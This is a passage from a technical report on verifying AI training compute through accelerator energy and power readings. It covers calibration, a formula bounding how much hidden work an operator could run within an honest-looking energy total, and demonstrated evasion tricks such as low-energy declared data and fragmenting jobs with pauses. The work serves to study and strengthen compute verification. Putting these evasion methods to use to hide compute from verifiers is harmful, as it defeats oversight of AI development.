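Surprisingly, power alone did better than power combined with traffic readings. The experiment did not establish why, but there are two likely reasons. The memory reading was crude. It gave the share of time that the memory interface was active, and the estimator converted this to bytes by assuming the maximum transfer speed. The inputs also overlapped, since a run that does more arithmetic usually uses more energy and moves more data. When arithmetic and data movement rise together, it is hard to estimate how much energy each one uses, and a poor fit can make the estimates worse on new workloads.

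The neural network used the same three signals, the duration, and ratios between the signals, such as energy relative to memory traffic. Its lower error suggests that the traffic readings contained some information that a sum of fixed energy amounts could not capture. However, its estimates were the easiest to distort when the developer later altered the workloads deliberately.

The results are encouraging, but the conditions were favourable. Both estimators used the boards' own sensors, and the workloads were small models training on randomly generated text. The developer excluded runs in which the GPU was active less than 80% of the time and used only one number format on each machine. This removed some of the variation from idle time and most of the variation from number format.

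Averaging over a large training run might not reduce the errors much. On the Jetson, overestimates and underestimates nearly cancelled across workloads, with an average signed error of −0.4%. But a large training run repeats nearly the same workload on thousands of accelerators for months. If the estimator is 15% too low for that workload, it will be about 15% too low for the whole run.

### Operations executed and operations required

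Compute thresholds usually concern the operations the training algorithm requires, but energy use depends on the operations the hardware executes. The most important difference between the two comes from recomputation, in which a training program discards intermediate results from the forward pass to save memory and calculates them again for the backward pass.

If the forward pass takes F operations and the backward pass 2F, an ordinary training step takes 3F. Repeating the whole forward pass raises this to 4F. The European Commission lets developers leave this recomputation out of their totals. A verifier who included it would report 4F when the legal total was 3F, an error of 25% of the reported figure, close to the permitted 30%. An operator who falsely claimed full recomputation could wrongly exclude a quarter of its operations from the legal total.

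Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues at NVIDIA found this difference in a real training run, described in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026). They measure executed operations with counters on the GPU. They multiply the share of clock cycles in which the tensor cores are active by the clock frequency as a fraction of its maximum. For a model with 8 billion weights training on 256 GB200 GPUs, the training software reported 26% utilization and the counters gave 34%. When the researchers added the recomputed forward pass to the software's formula, its figure rose to 33%.

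Padding causes a smaller difference. Programs divide a large matrix multiplication into tiles of a fixed size, such as 256 rows by 160 columns. If the matrix does not divide evenly, they fill the last tiles with zeros and process them in full. A matrix with 4,200 rows needs 17 tiles of 256 rows, or 4,352 rows, which adds 3.6% to the arithmetic. Pedersen and colleagues measured the effect on H100 and GB200 GPUs. For matrices of at least 4,096 × 4,096 whose sides were multiples of 128, padding added 2% to 3% on average and about 9% at most. For matrices smaller than 512 × 512, it could add more than 50%. Because the added values are zeros, padding probably increases energy use by a smaller percentage than it increases the number of executed operations.

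The required number can itself be uncertain. The usual formula for a language model is six operations per weight per token. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) compared this formula with a detailed calculation for Llama 3.1 405B. The formula gave 3.8 × 10^25 operations and the detailed calculation gave 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6%. The study also recommends counting only the weights that are active for each token, which matters for mixture-of-experts models.

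Mistakes in the software can be much larger. On a 288-GPU training job for a mixture-of-experts model, Pedersen and colleagues found that the software reported 54% utilization while the counters showed 26%. The software had assumed that the experts worked on larger inputs than they did. Correcting this assumption reduced the software's figure to 18%, so its original operation count was about three times too high. A verifier who calibrated an energy sensor against the original count would have built that error into every later estimate.

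The counters are more accurate than any energy-based estimate so far. In tests with 500 random matrix multiplications for each combination of GPU and format, at least 95% of the estimates, after a correction for padding, were within 2 percentage points of the true utilization. But the counters are part of the compute die, so they might be most useful for calibration on a machine that the verifier controls.

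Whether an operation counts toward a legal compute total can depend on its purpose. The European Commission counts the operations used to generate private synthetic training data, including data that the developer discards, but not those used to evaluate the finished model. Both tasks are inference and may use the same energy. A security die could measure how many operations each job executed, but the verifier would need other evidence to decide which jobs belong in the legal total.

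### Calibrating each new generation

Different cards of the same model need only small corrections. Kimpson and colleagues repeated their measurements on three more A100s, and the highest and lowest energies per operation agreed to within 2% to 3%. They did not compare chip generations. In Enskat and Wiesner's tests, each GPU model needed its own line relating power to utilization. One percentage point of utilization added 1.21 W on AMD's MI210 and 4.49 W on the A100, partly because a percentage point represents a different number of operations on each chip.

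New number formats make old calibrations unusable. NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, has circuits for 4-bit and 6-bit floating-point numbers that the A100 lacks. *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture* (2025) measured about 1,930 trillion operations a second in 16-bit format, 3,851 trillion in 8-bit and 7,700 trillion in 4-bit. If an accelerator sustained these rates on 1,000 W, the total energy per operation would be:

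- 16-bit: 1,000 W ÷ 1,930 trillion = 0.52 pJ
- 8-bit: 1,000 W ÷ 3,851 trillion = 0.26 pJ
- 4-bit: 1,000 W ÷ 7,700 trillion = 0.13 pJ

The lowest figure for the A100, 0.786 pJ, is six times the newer chip's 4-bit figure. A verifier who applied the A100 figure to 4-bit work on the newer chip would miss about five-sixths of the operations. The European Commission counts operations equally at every precision, so an operator who switched from 16-bit to 4-bit arithmetic could quadruple the legal count without using more power.

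The verifier cannot assume that halving the number of bits halves the energy per operation. *Dissecting the NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture with Microbenchmarks* (2025) reports that a smaller Blackwell chip, the GB203, drew 16.75 W in a 4-bit test, over 39 W in a 6-bit test and about 46 W in an 8-bit test. A Hopper chip drew about 55 W in the 8-bit test. Converting these power readings to energy per operation would also require the operation rate in each test.

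Current training runs can mix several formats. Pedersen and colleagues monitored a run on 6,144 GPUs that combined 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic and switched to 16-bit alone during several debugging periods. For mixed work, r is the average of the formats' energies per operation, weighted by the share of operations in each. With the Blackwell figures above, 1 kWh would power about 7 × 10^18 operations in 16-bit format, 2.8 × 10^19 in 4-bit, or 1.1 × 10^19 if the operations were split evenly between the two. The verifier would therefore need to know the mix and when it changed.

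Software can also change the energy per operation on the same chip. NVIDIA's matrix library chooses a program for each multiplication based on the matrix sizes, the number format and the GPU. Pedersen and colleagues note that the library can send work in TF32, a reduced-precision version of the 32-bit format, to circuits intended for 16-bit numbers. The declared format therefore does not always identify the circuits used, and a library update could make a calibration out of date.

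A security die would need its own calibration even on an A100, because the published figures probably include the power used by the memory stacks, which a sensor on the compute die's main supply would not measure. To calibrate the die, the verifier would have to run known workloads on assembled packages. These workloads would have to cover each number format, several kinds of data, a range of voltages, and both arithmetic-limited and memory-limited work.

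## How much work an honest-looking energy total can hide

Calibration gives a verifier a range for the energy the declared work should use. An operator can run that work at the low end of the range and use the saved energy for undeclared work, and the total will still fall within the range. In their study of covert compute, Kimpson and colleagues derive a formula for the hidden-compute bound, β, which is the largest fraction of the machine's capacity that could go to hidden work without the power record ruling it out. The numbers they put into the formula come from the A100's built-in energy counter, so applying them to a sensor inside the package is an inference.

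### Two limits on hidden work

The verifier knows how much energy the accelerator used over some window, such as a day, and how many operations the operator declared. The formula's bound on hidden work holds only if the energy reading is accurate and the declared work ran. The verifier cannot use a power meter to confirm that the declared work ran. If the operator ran something else in its place, the verifier would need another way to detect the substitution.

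The formula uses these quantities:

- T is the length of the window, in seconds.
- F is the accelerator's peak operation rate in the declared number format, so its capacity over the window is F·T operations.
- h is the declared work as a fraction of that capacity.
- r_high and r_low are the highest and lowest plausible energies per declared operation.
- r_hidden is the lowest possible energy per hidden operation.
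- ΔP0 is the gap between the highest and lowest plausible overhead power.
- γ is the peak rate of the hidden work's number format divided by that of the declared format.

The first limit is energy. Hidden work can only add to the total, so the verifier has reason for alarm only if the total is higher than any honest run could explain. The highest honest total is the declared work at r_high plus the highest plausible overhead. An operator with something to hide runs the declared work at r_low and keeps the overhead as low as it can. The difference is energy that the operator can spend without raising an alarm:

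spare energy = (r_high − r_low)·h·F·T + ΔP0·T

Dividing by r_hidden converts the spare energy to hidden operations, and dividing by F·T converts those to a fraction of capacity:

energy limit = s·h + b, where s = (r_high − r_low)/r_hidden and b = ΔP0/(r_hidden·F)

The second limit is time. The declared work occupies at least a fraction h of the window, even at peak speed. That leaves at most 1 − h for hidden work, which runs γ times as fast as declared work. The capacity limit is therefore (1 − h)γ. Hidden work has to satisfy both limits, so the bound is the smaller of the two:

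β(h) = min[s·h + b, (1 − h)γ]

The bound first rises with h, then falls. An almost idle machine has plenty of free time, but so little declared work that there is hardly any energy to divert. More declared work can hide more diverted energy, so the bound rises with slope s until free time becomes the scarcer resource. It then falls with slope γ, reaching zero when the machine is fully occupied. The two lines cross at h = (γ − b)/(s + γ). Because the operator decides how much work to declare, a verifier can rely only on the peak value.

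### The worst case on an A100

For their main result, Kimpson and colleagues assume that the declared work uses 16-bit floating point and that the verifier has confirmed this. Without that confirmation, s would be so large that energy would hardly limit hidden work. The hidden work uses 8-bit integers, which the A100 can process twice as fast, so γ is 2.

The declared work takes 1.10 to 2.19 pJ per operation, the range measured for 16-bit matrix multiplication on different data. For hidden work, the estimate uses 0.51 pJ, the lower 95% confidence limit on the measurement of 8-bit multiplications of zeros. The overhead range comes from 25 readings in five idle states, from a cold card with no program loaded to a card that had just finished a heavy job. Widening this range by 5% at each end to allow for counter error gives 59.8 to 101.0 W. The estimate uses the extremes because the operator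 can choose which state to leave the card in. Using the median reading for each state would have cut the uncertainty from 41.2 W to about 24 W.

With a peak of 312 trillion operations a second, the calculation is:

- s = (2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51 ≈ 2.14
- b = 41.2 W ÷ (0.51 pJ × 312 trillion per second) = 41.2 ÷ 159 ≈ 0.26
- h at the peak = (2 − 0.26) ÷ (2.14 + 2) ≈ 0.42
- β at the peak = (1 − 0.42) × 2 ≈ 1.16

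The same result can be expressed in watts. At 42% of capacity, the declared work runs at about 131 trillion operations a second. Its power could vary by 131 trillion × 1.09 pJ ≈ 143 W, depending on the data. Adding 41 W of uncertainty about overhead gives 184 W that the verifier cannot account for. At 0.51 pJ per operation, that could power about 361 trillion hidden operations a second, or 1.16 times the 16-bit peak.

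Unlike the hidden energy, the declared energies include a share of the overhead. The figures are still compatible because that share is nearly the same at both ends of the declared range, so it cancels in the subtraction.

| Declared work, h | Energy limit | Capacity limit | Bound, β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.26 | 2.00 | 0.26 |
| 0.20 | 0.69 | 1.60 | 0.69 |
| 0.42 | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 0.60 | 1.54 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
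| 0.80 | 1.97 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1.00 | 2.40 | 0 | 0 |

The bound can exceed one because it is a multiple of capacity, meaning what the machine could do over the whole window in the declared 16-bit format. Hidden 8-bit work runs at twice that speed, so the free 58% of the window has room for 1.16 times the 16-bit capacity. Over a day, the operator of an A100 could declare 1.1 × 10^19 operations and hide another 3.1 × 10^19.

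Those hidden integer operations would count toward California's threshold but not toward Europe's, if Europe's is read literally. Hidden 16-bit work is the more realistic case if the threshold counts floating-point operations or the operator is secretly training a large model. Kimpson and colleagues argue that nobody could train a frontier model in 8-bit integers. Hidden 16-bit work uses at least 0.76 pJ per operation and runs no faster than the declared work, which lowers the worst case to 0.66.

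Some of the assumptions overstate how much work an operator could hide. The capacity limit uses published peak speeds, but the researchers' own programs reached only 247 trillion operations a second in 16-bit format and 308 trillion in 8-bit. At those speeds, the worst case is 0.91. Real training is slower still. A training program that averages 40% of peak usually keeps the chip busy most of the time, so it would leave much less room for hidden work than the formula allows.

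The top of the declared range, 2.19 pJ per operation, may instead be too low, because the range comes from isolated matrix multiplications. The transformer layer that Kimpson and colleagues tested took up to 3.21 pJ per operation, even with most of its arithmetic in 8-bit integers. A verifier who set the alarm at 2.19 pJ would probably flag honest work on real models. Raising the top of the range to 3.21 pJ would avoid that, but the formula's worst case would then be about 1.43. This is only a rough illustration, because it combines measurements from two kinds of work.

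### A test with matched energy

The formula sets each unknown to the value that helps the operator most, but a real run may not be able to reach all those values at once. To measure how much an operator could hide in practice, Kimpson and colleagues compared pairs of ten-second runs on an A100. The two runs in each pair executed the same number of declared 16-bit operations. The honest run used data that takes a lot of energy to process, then idled until the window ended. The cheating run used data that takes little energy to process and put the energy saved into hidden 8-bit multiplications. It passed if its total energy stayed below the honest runs' average plus three standard deviations.

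Cheating runs passed with hidden work equal to 0.19, 0.29 and 0.41 of the machine's capacity. In the last case, the declared work was 21.6% of capacity, or 6.7 × 10^14 operations. The published energies per operation explain the result:

- Declared work in the honest run: 6.7 × 10^14 × 1.84 pJ ≈ 1,240 J
- Declared work in the cheating run: 6.7 × 10^14 × 0.82 pJ ≈ 550 J
- Hidden work: 690 J ÷ 0.54 pJ ≈ 1.3 × 10^15 operations, or 0.41 of capacity

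At the same level of declared work, the formula's maximum is 0.72. The test fell short because neither run reached the extremes of the measured ranges. It also could not reach the formula's worst case at 42% declared work, because these programs ran out of time in the window once declared work passed about 24%. Up to that level, the formula's highest value is about 0.77, but a faster program could extend the range, so Kimpson and colleagues do not present 0.77 as a bound. The true worst case for an energy meter with a confirmed number format therefore lies between 0.41, which they demonstrated, and 1.16, the formula's overall maximum.

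Two features of the test limit how far its result applies to real agreements. The hidden operations used 0.54 pJ each, about as much as multiplying zeros, which computes nothing. If the same 690 J had gone to transformer work at 2.53 pJ per operation, the hidden share would have been about 0.09. The verifier also checked only the total energy. The honest run idled after its declared work and the cheating run did not, so a second-by-second record would probably have distinguished them if the operator had declared a schedule in advance. Kimpson and colleagues expect such records to constrain an operator further but have not worked out by how much.

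### Attacks on a working estimator

The developer of the V100 estimator tried to fool a working system. The attacks could not tamper with the readings, could use at most twice the GPU time of an honest run with the same number of operations, and kept all work in 16-bit format.

Under the strongest strategy, the estimator's median error rose to about 25%, compared with 10% to 15% on honest workloads. In the worst configuration, its estimate was 41% too low, so the true operation count was about 1.7 times the estimate. Unusually large batches had the clearest effect, probably because they use each weight more times after fetching it from memory. An estimator calibrated on smaller batches would then overestimate the energy per operation. Unusual numbers of attention heads, the parallel parts of the attention step, also produced some large errors.

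Limiting the GPUs' power did not affect the error. This is surprising, because a lower power limit should reduce the voltage and therefore the energy per operation. The developer did not explain the result, so it is weak evidence that a verifier can ignore voltage.

Another attack targeted the software that detects when a job starts and ends. Pauses of several seconds made it record one training run as four jobs, but much shorter pauses after every step did not have this effect. A security die that added up energy continuously would avoid this failure, although the verifier would still have to work out how much of the energy each job used.

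The V100 figures are errors in the count for a job that the verifier can see, while β measures extra work as a share of the whole machine, so the two cannot be compared directly. The V100 tests also covered only a few strategies, and the same person designed the estimator and attacked it. The tests show that ordinary software settings can produce errors of this size, but a state with more time and expertise could produce larger ones. On the other hand, nobody checked whether the altered settings would train a good model.

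### What would tighten the bound

Kimpson and colleagues then ask how far the bound would fall if the verifier knew more. The conditions in each row of the table also apply to the rows below it.

| Added condition | Change in the formula | Worst-case β | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier confirms the declared number format | Declared range is 1.10 to 2.19 pJ | 1.16 | Energies measured, confirmation assumed |
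| Verifier re-runs the declared work | Declared uncertainty falls from 1.09 to 0.05 pJ | 0.34 | Uncertainty assumed |
| Hidden work is limited to measured transformer blocks | Hidden energy rises from 0.51 to 2.53 pJ | 0.071 | Energy measured, limit assumed |
| Overhead cannot be that of a cold card | ΔP0 falls from 41.2 to 31.3 W | 0.059 | Powers measured, card's state assumed |
| Verifier reads the overhead directly | ΔP0 falls to about 8.5 W | 0.030 | Trusted reading assumed |

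The verifier could re-run the declared work on its own hardware, with the operator's real data, and measure the energy. This would expose the trick in the matched-energy test, because the verifier would see that the data took little energy to process. Some uncertainty would remain, since the verifier's accelerators are not identical to the operator's. Kimpson and colleagues assumed a gap of 0.05 pJ between them. The differences they found among A100s would give a bound of 0.29 to 0.32, and a gap of 0.2 pJ, which they suggest for hardware from different vendors, would give about 0.54. Even with perfectly matched accelerators, the bound would be 0.26, because re-running the work does not measure the overhead.

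The verifier would also need to run the same software. *Joule is FLOP* (Liu, Mo and colleagues, 2026) presents a matrix multiplication program for the B200 that used 5.6% less energy than the best program in NVIDIA's library for the same calculation. A similar difference on an A100 would be roughly 0.1 pJ per operation, which would raise the bound to about 0.4.

More seriously, re-running helps little unless the verifier knows the original work's clock and voltage. With the 1.5-fold voltage effect that Kimpson and colleagues assume, declared work that took 2.19 pJ at the highest voltage would take about 1.46 pJ at the lowest. The uncertainty would then be 0.73 pJ instead of 0.05 pJ, and the formula would give a bound of about 0.98. Kimpson and colleagues similarly conclude that the bound stays near 1 without this information. They mention three ways to get it, none of which is ready for use: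 the chip could certify its own clock readings, the facility could lock its clocks, or an outside sensor could pick up the clock from electromagnetic emissions.

The largest reduction, from 0.34 to 0.071, comes from assuming that the hidden work is useful and that useful work takes at least as much energy per operation as the two transformer configurations the researchers measured. Each joule of spare energy can then power about a fifth as many hidden operations. The assumption is reasonable for a secret training run, but the measurements do not establish a minimum for all useful computation, and an operator would have a strong incentive to find useful work that takes less energy per operation. If the verifier made this assumption without re-running the declared work, the formula would give about 0.40.

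The overhead condition is the easiest to justify. The declared and hidden work together keep the card busy for the whole window, so its overhead cannot be that of a cold card with no program loaded. Keeping only the 15 readings taken with a program and its data loaded raises the lowest plausible overhead from 59.8 to 69.7 W. This changes the bound only slightly. Overhead still accounts for about 70% of the remaining 0.059, so measuring overhead directly would halve the bound.

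### Limits of the measurements

All these figures come from A100s in one computing cluster with one NVIDIA driver version. The formula should hold for other accelerators, but the numbers will change. The transformer and matched-energy tests also ran on different cards from the one that supplied the declared range. Energies agreed to within 2% to 3% across cards of this model, so this should matter little for the headline result, but a 3% difference is most of the 0.05 pJ that the re-running condition allows.

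The lack of control over the clock matters more. The chip stayed between 1,335 and 1,410 MHz while the researchers measured the declared range. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *EnergAIzer*, ran an A100 at frequencies from 510 to 1,410 MHz, so an operator who controls the clock can choose from a much wider range. At lower voltages, both declared and hidden operations would take less energy, and the formula would give a higher bound. But a slower chip has less capacity, which the formula doesn't account for because it always assumes peak speed. It is unclear how much an operator would gain overall.

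Data movement could also widen the declared range. Kimpson and colleagues measured the 4% effect on only one size of matrix. Lee and colleagues compared two sets of multiplications that ran for about the same time on an A100, and found that one drew 197 W and the other 236 W because their cache hit rates differed.

The formula also treats the energy total as exact, apart from the 5% allowance on overhead. NVIDIA publishes no accuracy figure for the A100's energy counter, and a separate meter would also have errors. A meter that read 5% low on an accelerator drawing 400 W would miss 20 W, which could power hidden 8-bit multiplications equal to 0.13 of capacity, or transformer work equal to 0.025 of capacity. The 0.13 is small compared with 1.16, but the 0.025 is a large addition to a bound of 0.059.

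Finally, the bound applies to a single accelerator. An operator with thousands could choose how to spread the declared work among them, and Kimpson and colleagues leave bounding that case as an open problem.

### What a security die could add

A security die could supply some of the missing information. The matches in this table are inferences from the die's position in the package, and no published experiment has tested them.

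| Condition | What a security die could measure | What the verifier would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed number format | Nothing that settles it | A trusted check on the software or the compute die |
| Useful re-running | Supply voltage, and perhaps the clock | The declared program and data, and matching hardware |
| Limit on hidden work | Nothing | An assumption about what the operator wants |
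| Known overhead | Power on each supply rail, and temperature | A way to separate leakage from arithmetic |

Voltage is the most valuable of these measurements and the easiest to obtain. Knowing it would remove the main obstacle to re-running the declared work. The reading would have to be accurate, because a 1% error, or 8 mV on a 0.8 V supply, causes a 2% error in energy per operation. At 2.19 pJ per operation, that is about 0.04 pJ, nearly all of the uncertainty that the bound of 0.34 allows. The voltage can easily drop by more than 8 mV across the copper between the sensor and the transistors when the current exceeds a thousand amperes, so the verifier would have to use the measured current to correct for the drop.

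Liu and colleagues provide some evidence that voltage readings improve energy estimates. They predicted the energy use of honest programs on a B200 from counts of arithmetic and data transfers. Assuming a fixed energy per operation gave an average error of 5.9% and a worst error of 25%. A model that also counted data transfers, but ignored voltage, had an average error of 2.3% and a worst error of 10.5%. Adding the measured relation between clock speed and voltage reduced these to 0.95% and 4.0%. These programs all ran within a narrow range of clock speeds near the chip's power limit. If an operator deliberately changed the clock speed, ignoring voltage would cause larger errors, so measuring it should help more.

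One voltage reading may not be enough, because the B200's processing cores, cache and memory have separate voltages, and its two compute dies can run at different clock speeds if one has more working cores than the other. The security die would need a reading for each supply. If the compute die adjusts some voltages internally, a sensor in the package would not measure the final value.

The clock would be harder to measure, because one cycle at 1,410 MHz lasts 0.7 nanoseconds and the voltage sensors that could sit on a security die sample only every few nanoseconds. A radio-frequency pickup might detect the clock, and it would be closer to the source than the antenna that Kimpson and colleagues propose placing beside the rack. They suggest that a verifier could work out the voltage from the clock, since each chip has a fixed relation between the two. Liu and colleagues found that NVIDIA's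 RTX PRO 6000 switches between two such relations as its temperature changes, so this method may not always work and a direct voltage reading would be safer. Knowing the clock would still be useful for the capacity limit, because a chip that ran at half speed could have executed at most half as many operations as at full speed.

Separate power readings for each rail would reduce but not eliminate the uncertainty about overhead. A sensor could measure the memory stacks and external links separately, so an operator could no longer save energy there and use it for hidden arithmetic. Leakage is harder to isolate because it flows through the same rail as the arithmetic. The security die could estimate leakage from temperature, or measure the compute die's power during idle periods that the operator declares.

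*Estimating LLM Training FLOPs on the Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* describes a small experiment on a board whose sensor has three channels, which cover the whole board, the processors and the memory system. Even with these three readings, overhead was probably the least certain constant in the estimator, because there is no way to keep a GPU job active without doing any work.

The energy used to move data inside the compute die is also hard to measure separately. Liu and colleagues attributed 17.9% of the energy of a standard matrix multiplication on a B200 to moving data. Reads from the memory stacks accounted for 3.8 percentage points and transfers between the two compute dies for 3.1. The other 11 points went to moving data from the cache into the cores, which a sensor on the memory's power supply would not register.

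If the security die made re-running useful and reduced the overhead uncertainty to 8.5 W, the formula would give a bound of about 0.14 without any restriction on the hidden work. With the better overhead reading but no re-running, the bound would still be about 1.06. The die's measurements are therefore much more useful to a verifier who can also re-run the declared work.

Power readings cannot supply the remaining information. The verifier needs separate evidence of the number format, such as a counter on the compute die that it has reason to trust. The operator has to supply the data values, which it may regard as secret. Energy measurements cannot show what a calculation was for. A verifier could rely on the lowest bounds, 0.071 and below, only after deciding that hidden low-energy operations, such as multiplications of zeros, are not a threat.

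## How training and inference differ in power and activity records

Changes in power over time can indicate the purpose of a calculation, which total energy cannot. Training repeats the same cycle thousands of times, and the cycle includes steps that inference lacks. Three studies from 2026 used such patterns to tell the two apart, one with the accelerator's own counters, one with a cable probe and one with a simulated facility meter. All three methods worked well when the operator wasn't trying to hide the workload. Nobody has published such a test with a sensor inside the package, so the conclusions below about a security die are inferred rather than tested.

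### The phases of each workload

| Phase | What limits its speed | Power draw |
|---|---|---|
| Training: forward pass | Arithmetic | High and fairly steady |
| Training: backward pass | Arithmetic | High, for about twice as long |
| Training: optimizer update | Memory | A short dip |
| Training: gradient exchange | Network | A drop shared by every accelerator in the run |
| Inference: prefill | Arithmetic | A short peak |
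| Inference: decode | Memory | Usually lower, without a fixed rhythm |

The optimizer update causes a dip because the chip does only a few operations on each number it fetches. Adam, the most common optimizer, keeps two running averages for each weight. At every update the chip reads the weight, its gradient and both averages, then writes back everything except the gradient. For a model with 8 billion weights on an H200, whose memory link carries 4.8 TB/s:

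- Data moved in the update: 8 billion × 7 reads and writes × 4 bytes = 224 GB
- Time for the update: 224 GB ÷ 4.8 TB/s ≈ 47 milliseconds
- Arithmetic in the forward and backward passes, with 4,096 tokens: 6 × 8 billion × 4,096 ≈ 2 × 10^14 operations
- Time for both passes at 500 trillion operations a second: about 0.4 seconds

The arithmetic circuits are therefore nearly idle for about a tenth of each step.

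When many accelerators train together, their power falls as they pause to exchange gradients, but estimates of the drop differ widely. Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, modelled computing as taking up 55% to 80% of each cycle, with power about 30% lower for the rest. *EasyRider* (2026) reports that large clusters may shed 80% to 95% of their load within a fraction of a second. The size of the drop depends partly on how much of the exchange happens while the chips are still computing. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, measured the power used to develop Olmo 3, a family of open language models. During the main phase of training, where communication and computation overlapped well, the H100s averaged 620 to 649 W. If an H100 switched between its rated 700 W and an idle 100 W, pauses could take up only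 9% to 13% of the time at that average.

Faster changes also occur within the high-power phase. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) puts some of these changes at 5 to 30 Hz.

Power and activity are less synchronized across servers during inference than during training. Prefill is much like a training forward pass, but requests arrive at different times. In decode, a server typically adds new requests and removes finished ones after every token, so its workload keeps changing. Different servers rarely reach peak power at the same time. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* cites earlier measurements from Microsoft's data centres, in which training peaks left about 3% of the power capacity unused, compared with about 21% for inference.

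An accelerator's average power does not reliably distinguish training from inference. Morrison and colleagues estimate that H100s generating text at full load drew about 600 W, close to the figure for training. Rahman and Tajdari found a similar overlap in arithmetic intensity, the number of operations per byte moved. Of the 286 configurations of inference and other forward-only work they tried on an H100, 35% fell within the training range. A classifier therefore needs information about how the readings change over time.

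### Counters on the accelerator

Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs on nine NVIDIA GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference, and 185 were other work such as scientific simulation, cryptocurrency mining and video rendering. They took nine measurements each second, including power, memory use and the share of time the processor was active.

They cut the records into windows, usually of 30 seconds, and reduced each window to 166 numbers, including the average and spread of each reading and how closely power at one moment matched power a few seconds later. A random forest then classified each window. It is a set of 400 decision trees, each fitted to a different random sample of the examples, that vote on the answer. The version they recommend works in two stages. The first separates AI from other work. The second separates training from inference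 without using absolute levels of power, memory or clock speed, so that it does not depend on how much power a particular GPU draws.

The classifier was right 98.2% of the time. It recognised 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work as training. These figures seem to include disguised training, because they cover nearly all of the runs. On undisguised work only, a classifier averaged 97.6% accuracy when tested on workloads it had not been fitted to.

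A false-alarm rate of 3% would be a problem in a large facility. Suppose 100 of 10,000 accelerators are training. In any one window, the classifier would correctly flag about 99 of them and wrongly flag about 303 others, so only about a quarter of its alarms would be right. A verifier would have to combine many windows before acting, but combining them helps less if the same workload triggers the same mistake every time.

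The classifier's accuracy also depended on which GPUs supplied the examples. When Rahman and Tajdari fitted it to one data-centre GPU and tested it on another, accuracy stayed above 90%. When they fitted it to a consumer GPU and tested it on a data-centre one, accuracy often fell below 50%, which is worse than guessing. When they fitted it to eight GPU models and tested it on the ninth, accuracy was at least 99.4%. A verifier could therefore probably classify workloads on a new accelerator using examples from a varied set of older ones.

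One reading a second is usually too slow to follow individual training steps, so these results probably rely on slower patterns, such as how memory use grows at the start of a job.

### A probe on the power cable

Gargiulo and Kulp recorded much faster changes, but in only one signal. Their cable probe, a type called a Rogowski coil, picked up only changes in current above 34 Hz. They used 17 open language models with 4 to 21 billion weights. Each model ran inference and three kinds of training:

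- full fine-tuning, which continues training all of an existing model's weights
- low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights
- gradient accumulation, which adds up the gradients from several batches before each update

The researchers made ten five-second recordings of each combination. Another 250 recordings covered 25 non-AI activities, including sorting, copying data and idling, bringing the total to 930.

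Their classifier was also a two-stage random forest, with 30 inputs. Fourteen were the shares of the signal in different frequency bands, and others described the shape and repetition of the current over time. On models it had not been fitted to, it separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, compared with 55% for always answering "training".

The optimizer update was the most recognisable part of training. It was quieter than the passes around it and had a different mix of frequencies. With almost all of the signal below 20 kHz and the clearest differences between phases below 200 Hz, the classifier did not need the probe's full speed:

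| Samples per second | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 9.8 million | 96.6% |
| 610,000 | 96.8% |
| 153,000 | 94.9% |
| 76,000 | 92.1% |
| 38,000 | 94.6% |

Accuracy was higher at 38,000 samples a second than at 76,000, so differences of a point or two in this table probably mean little.

The experiment made training easier to recognise because every training recording contained at least one complete optimizer update. For three models, Gargiulo and Kulp reduced the number of accumulated batches so that a full cycle would fit into five seconds. A large run may update less often. The earlier example with 64 A100s had a step of 6.3 seconds, so about a fifth of five-second windows would contain no update, a problem that longer windows would solve.

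The inference recordings were also unusual because they consisted of repeated prefill-style passes, with the same batch size as training and no decoding. This made the test demanding in one way, since the inference closely resembled a training forward pass, but it left out decoding, which takes up most of the time in many chatbots. Decoding is limited by memory, as optimizer updates are, so a short burst of it between two prefill passes might look like an optimizer update. The recordings cannot be used to check whether the classifier would confuse the two.

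### Tracking the rhythm of a facility

Kimpson and colleagues looked for slower patterns in simulated readings from a facility meter. Their simulated training follows Ko and Zhu's model, with a power pattern that repeats 0.5 to 1.5 times a second. They built their own inference model from random fluctuations between 0.1 and 4 Hz, slower changes in load, and occasional peaks for prefill. In both cases, the main job uses 90% of the AI workload's peak power, and eight small training and fine-tuning runs share the rest. The detector must therefore find one dominant training run among several minor ones.

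A simple search for a peak at one frequency fails because the step cadence drifts. One overheating chip or congested network link can slow the whole run for minutes or hours. The tracker follows the cadence as it moves:

1. Cut a five-minute record into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds each.
2. For each frame, measure the strength of the signal at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz.
3. Calculate each frequency's contrast, the logarithm of its strength divided by the median strength in that frame.
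4. Choose one frequency in each frame, so that together they form the path with the highest score.
5. Report training if the score exceeds a threshold that only 1% of simulated records without the dominant run exceed.

The formula for the score is:

score = (sum of the contrasts along the path − number of frequency steps moved) / number of frames

The penalty for moving helps distinguish a real cadence from random noise, which also has a strongest frequency in every frame. The noise frequency jumps around, while a real cadence usually moves by a step or less from one frame to the next and so loses few points. There are 23^36 possible paths, too many to try, so the tracker uses the Viterbi algorithm, which keeps only the best path to each frequency in each frame. This takes about 19,000 comparisons and still finds the best path overall.

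The table shows how often the tracker and a fixed-frequency search detected training, both at a 1% false-alarm rate. Drift is how far the cadence typically is from its average.

| Drift | Tracker | Fixed-frequency search |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 98% |
| 0.1 Hz | 100% | 59% |
| 0.4 Hz | 100% | 23% |

The tracker still detected 96% of runs with a drift of 1.5 Hz, an extreme amount for a cadence of about 1 Hz. With a 1% false-alarm rate per five-minute record, an honest facility would have about three false alarms a day, so here too a verifier would have to combine records.

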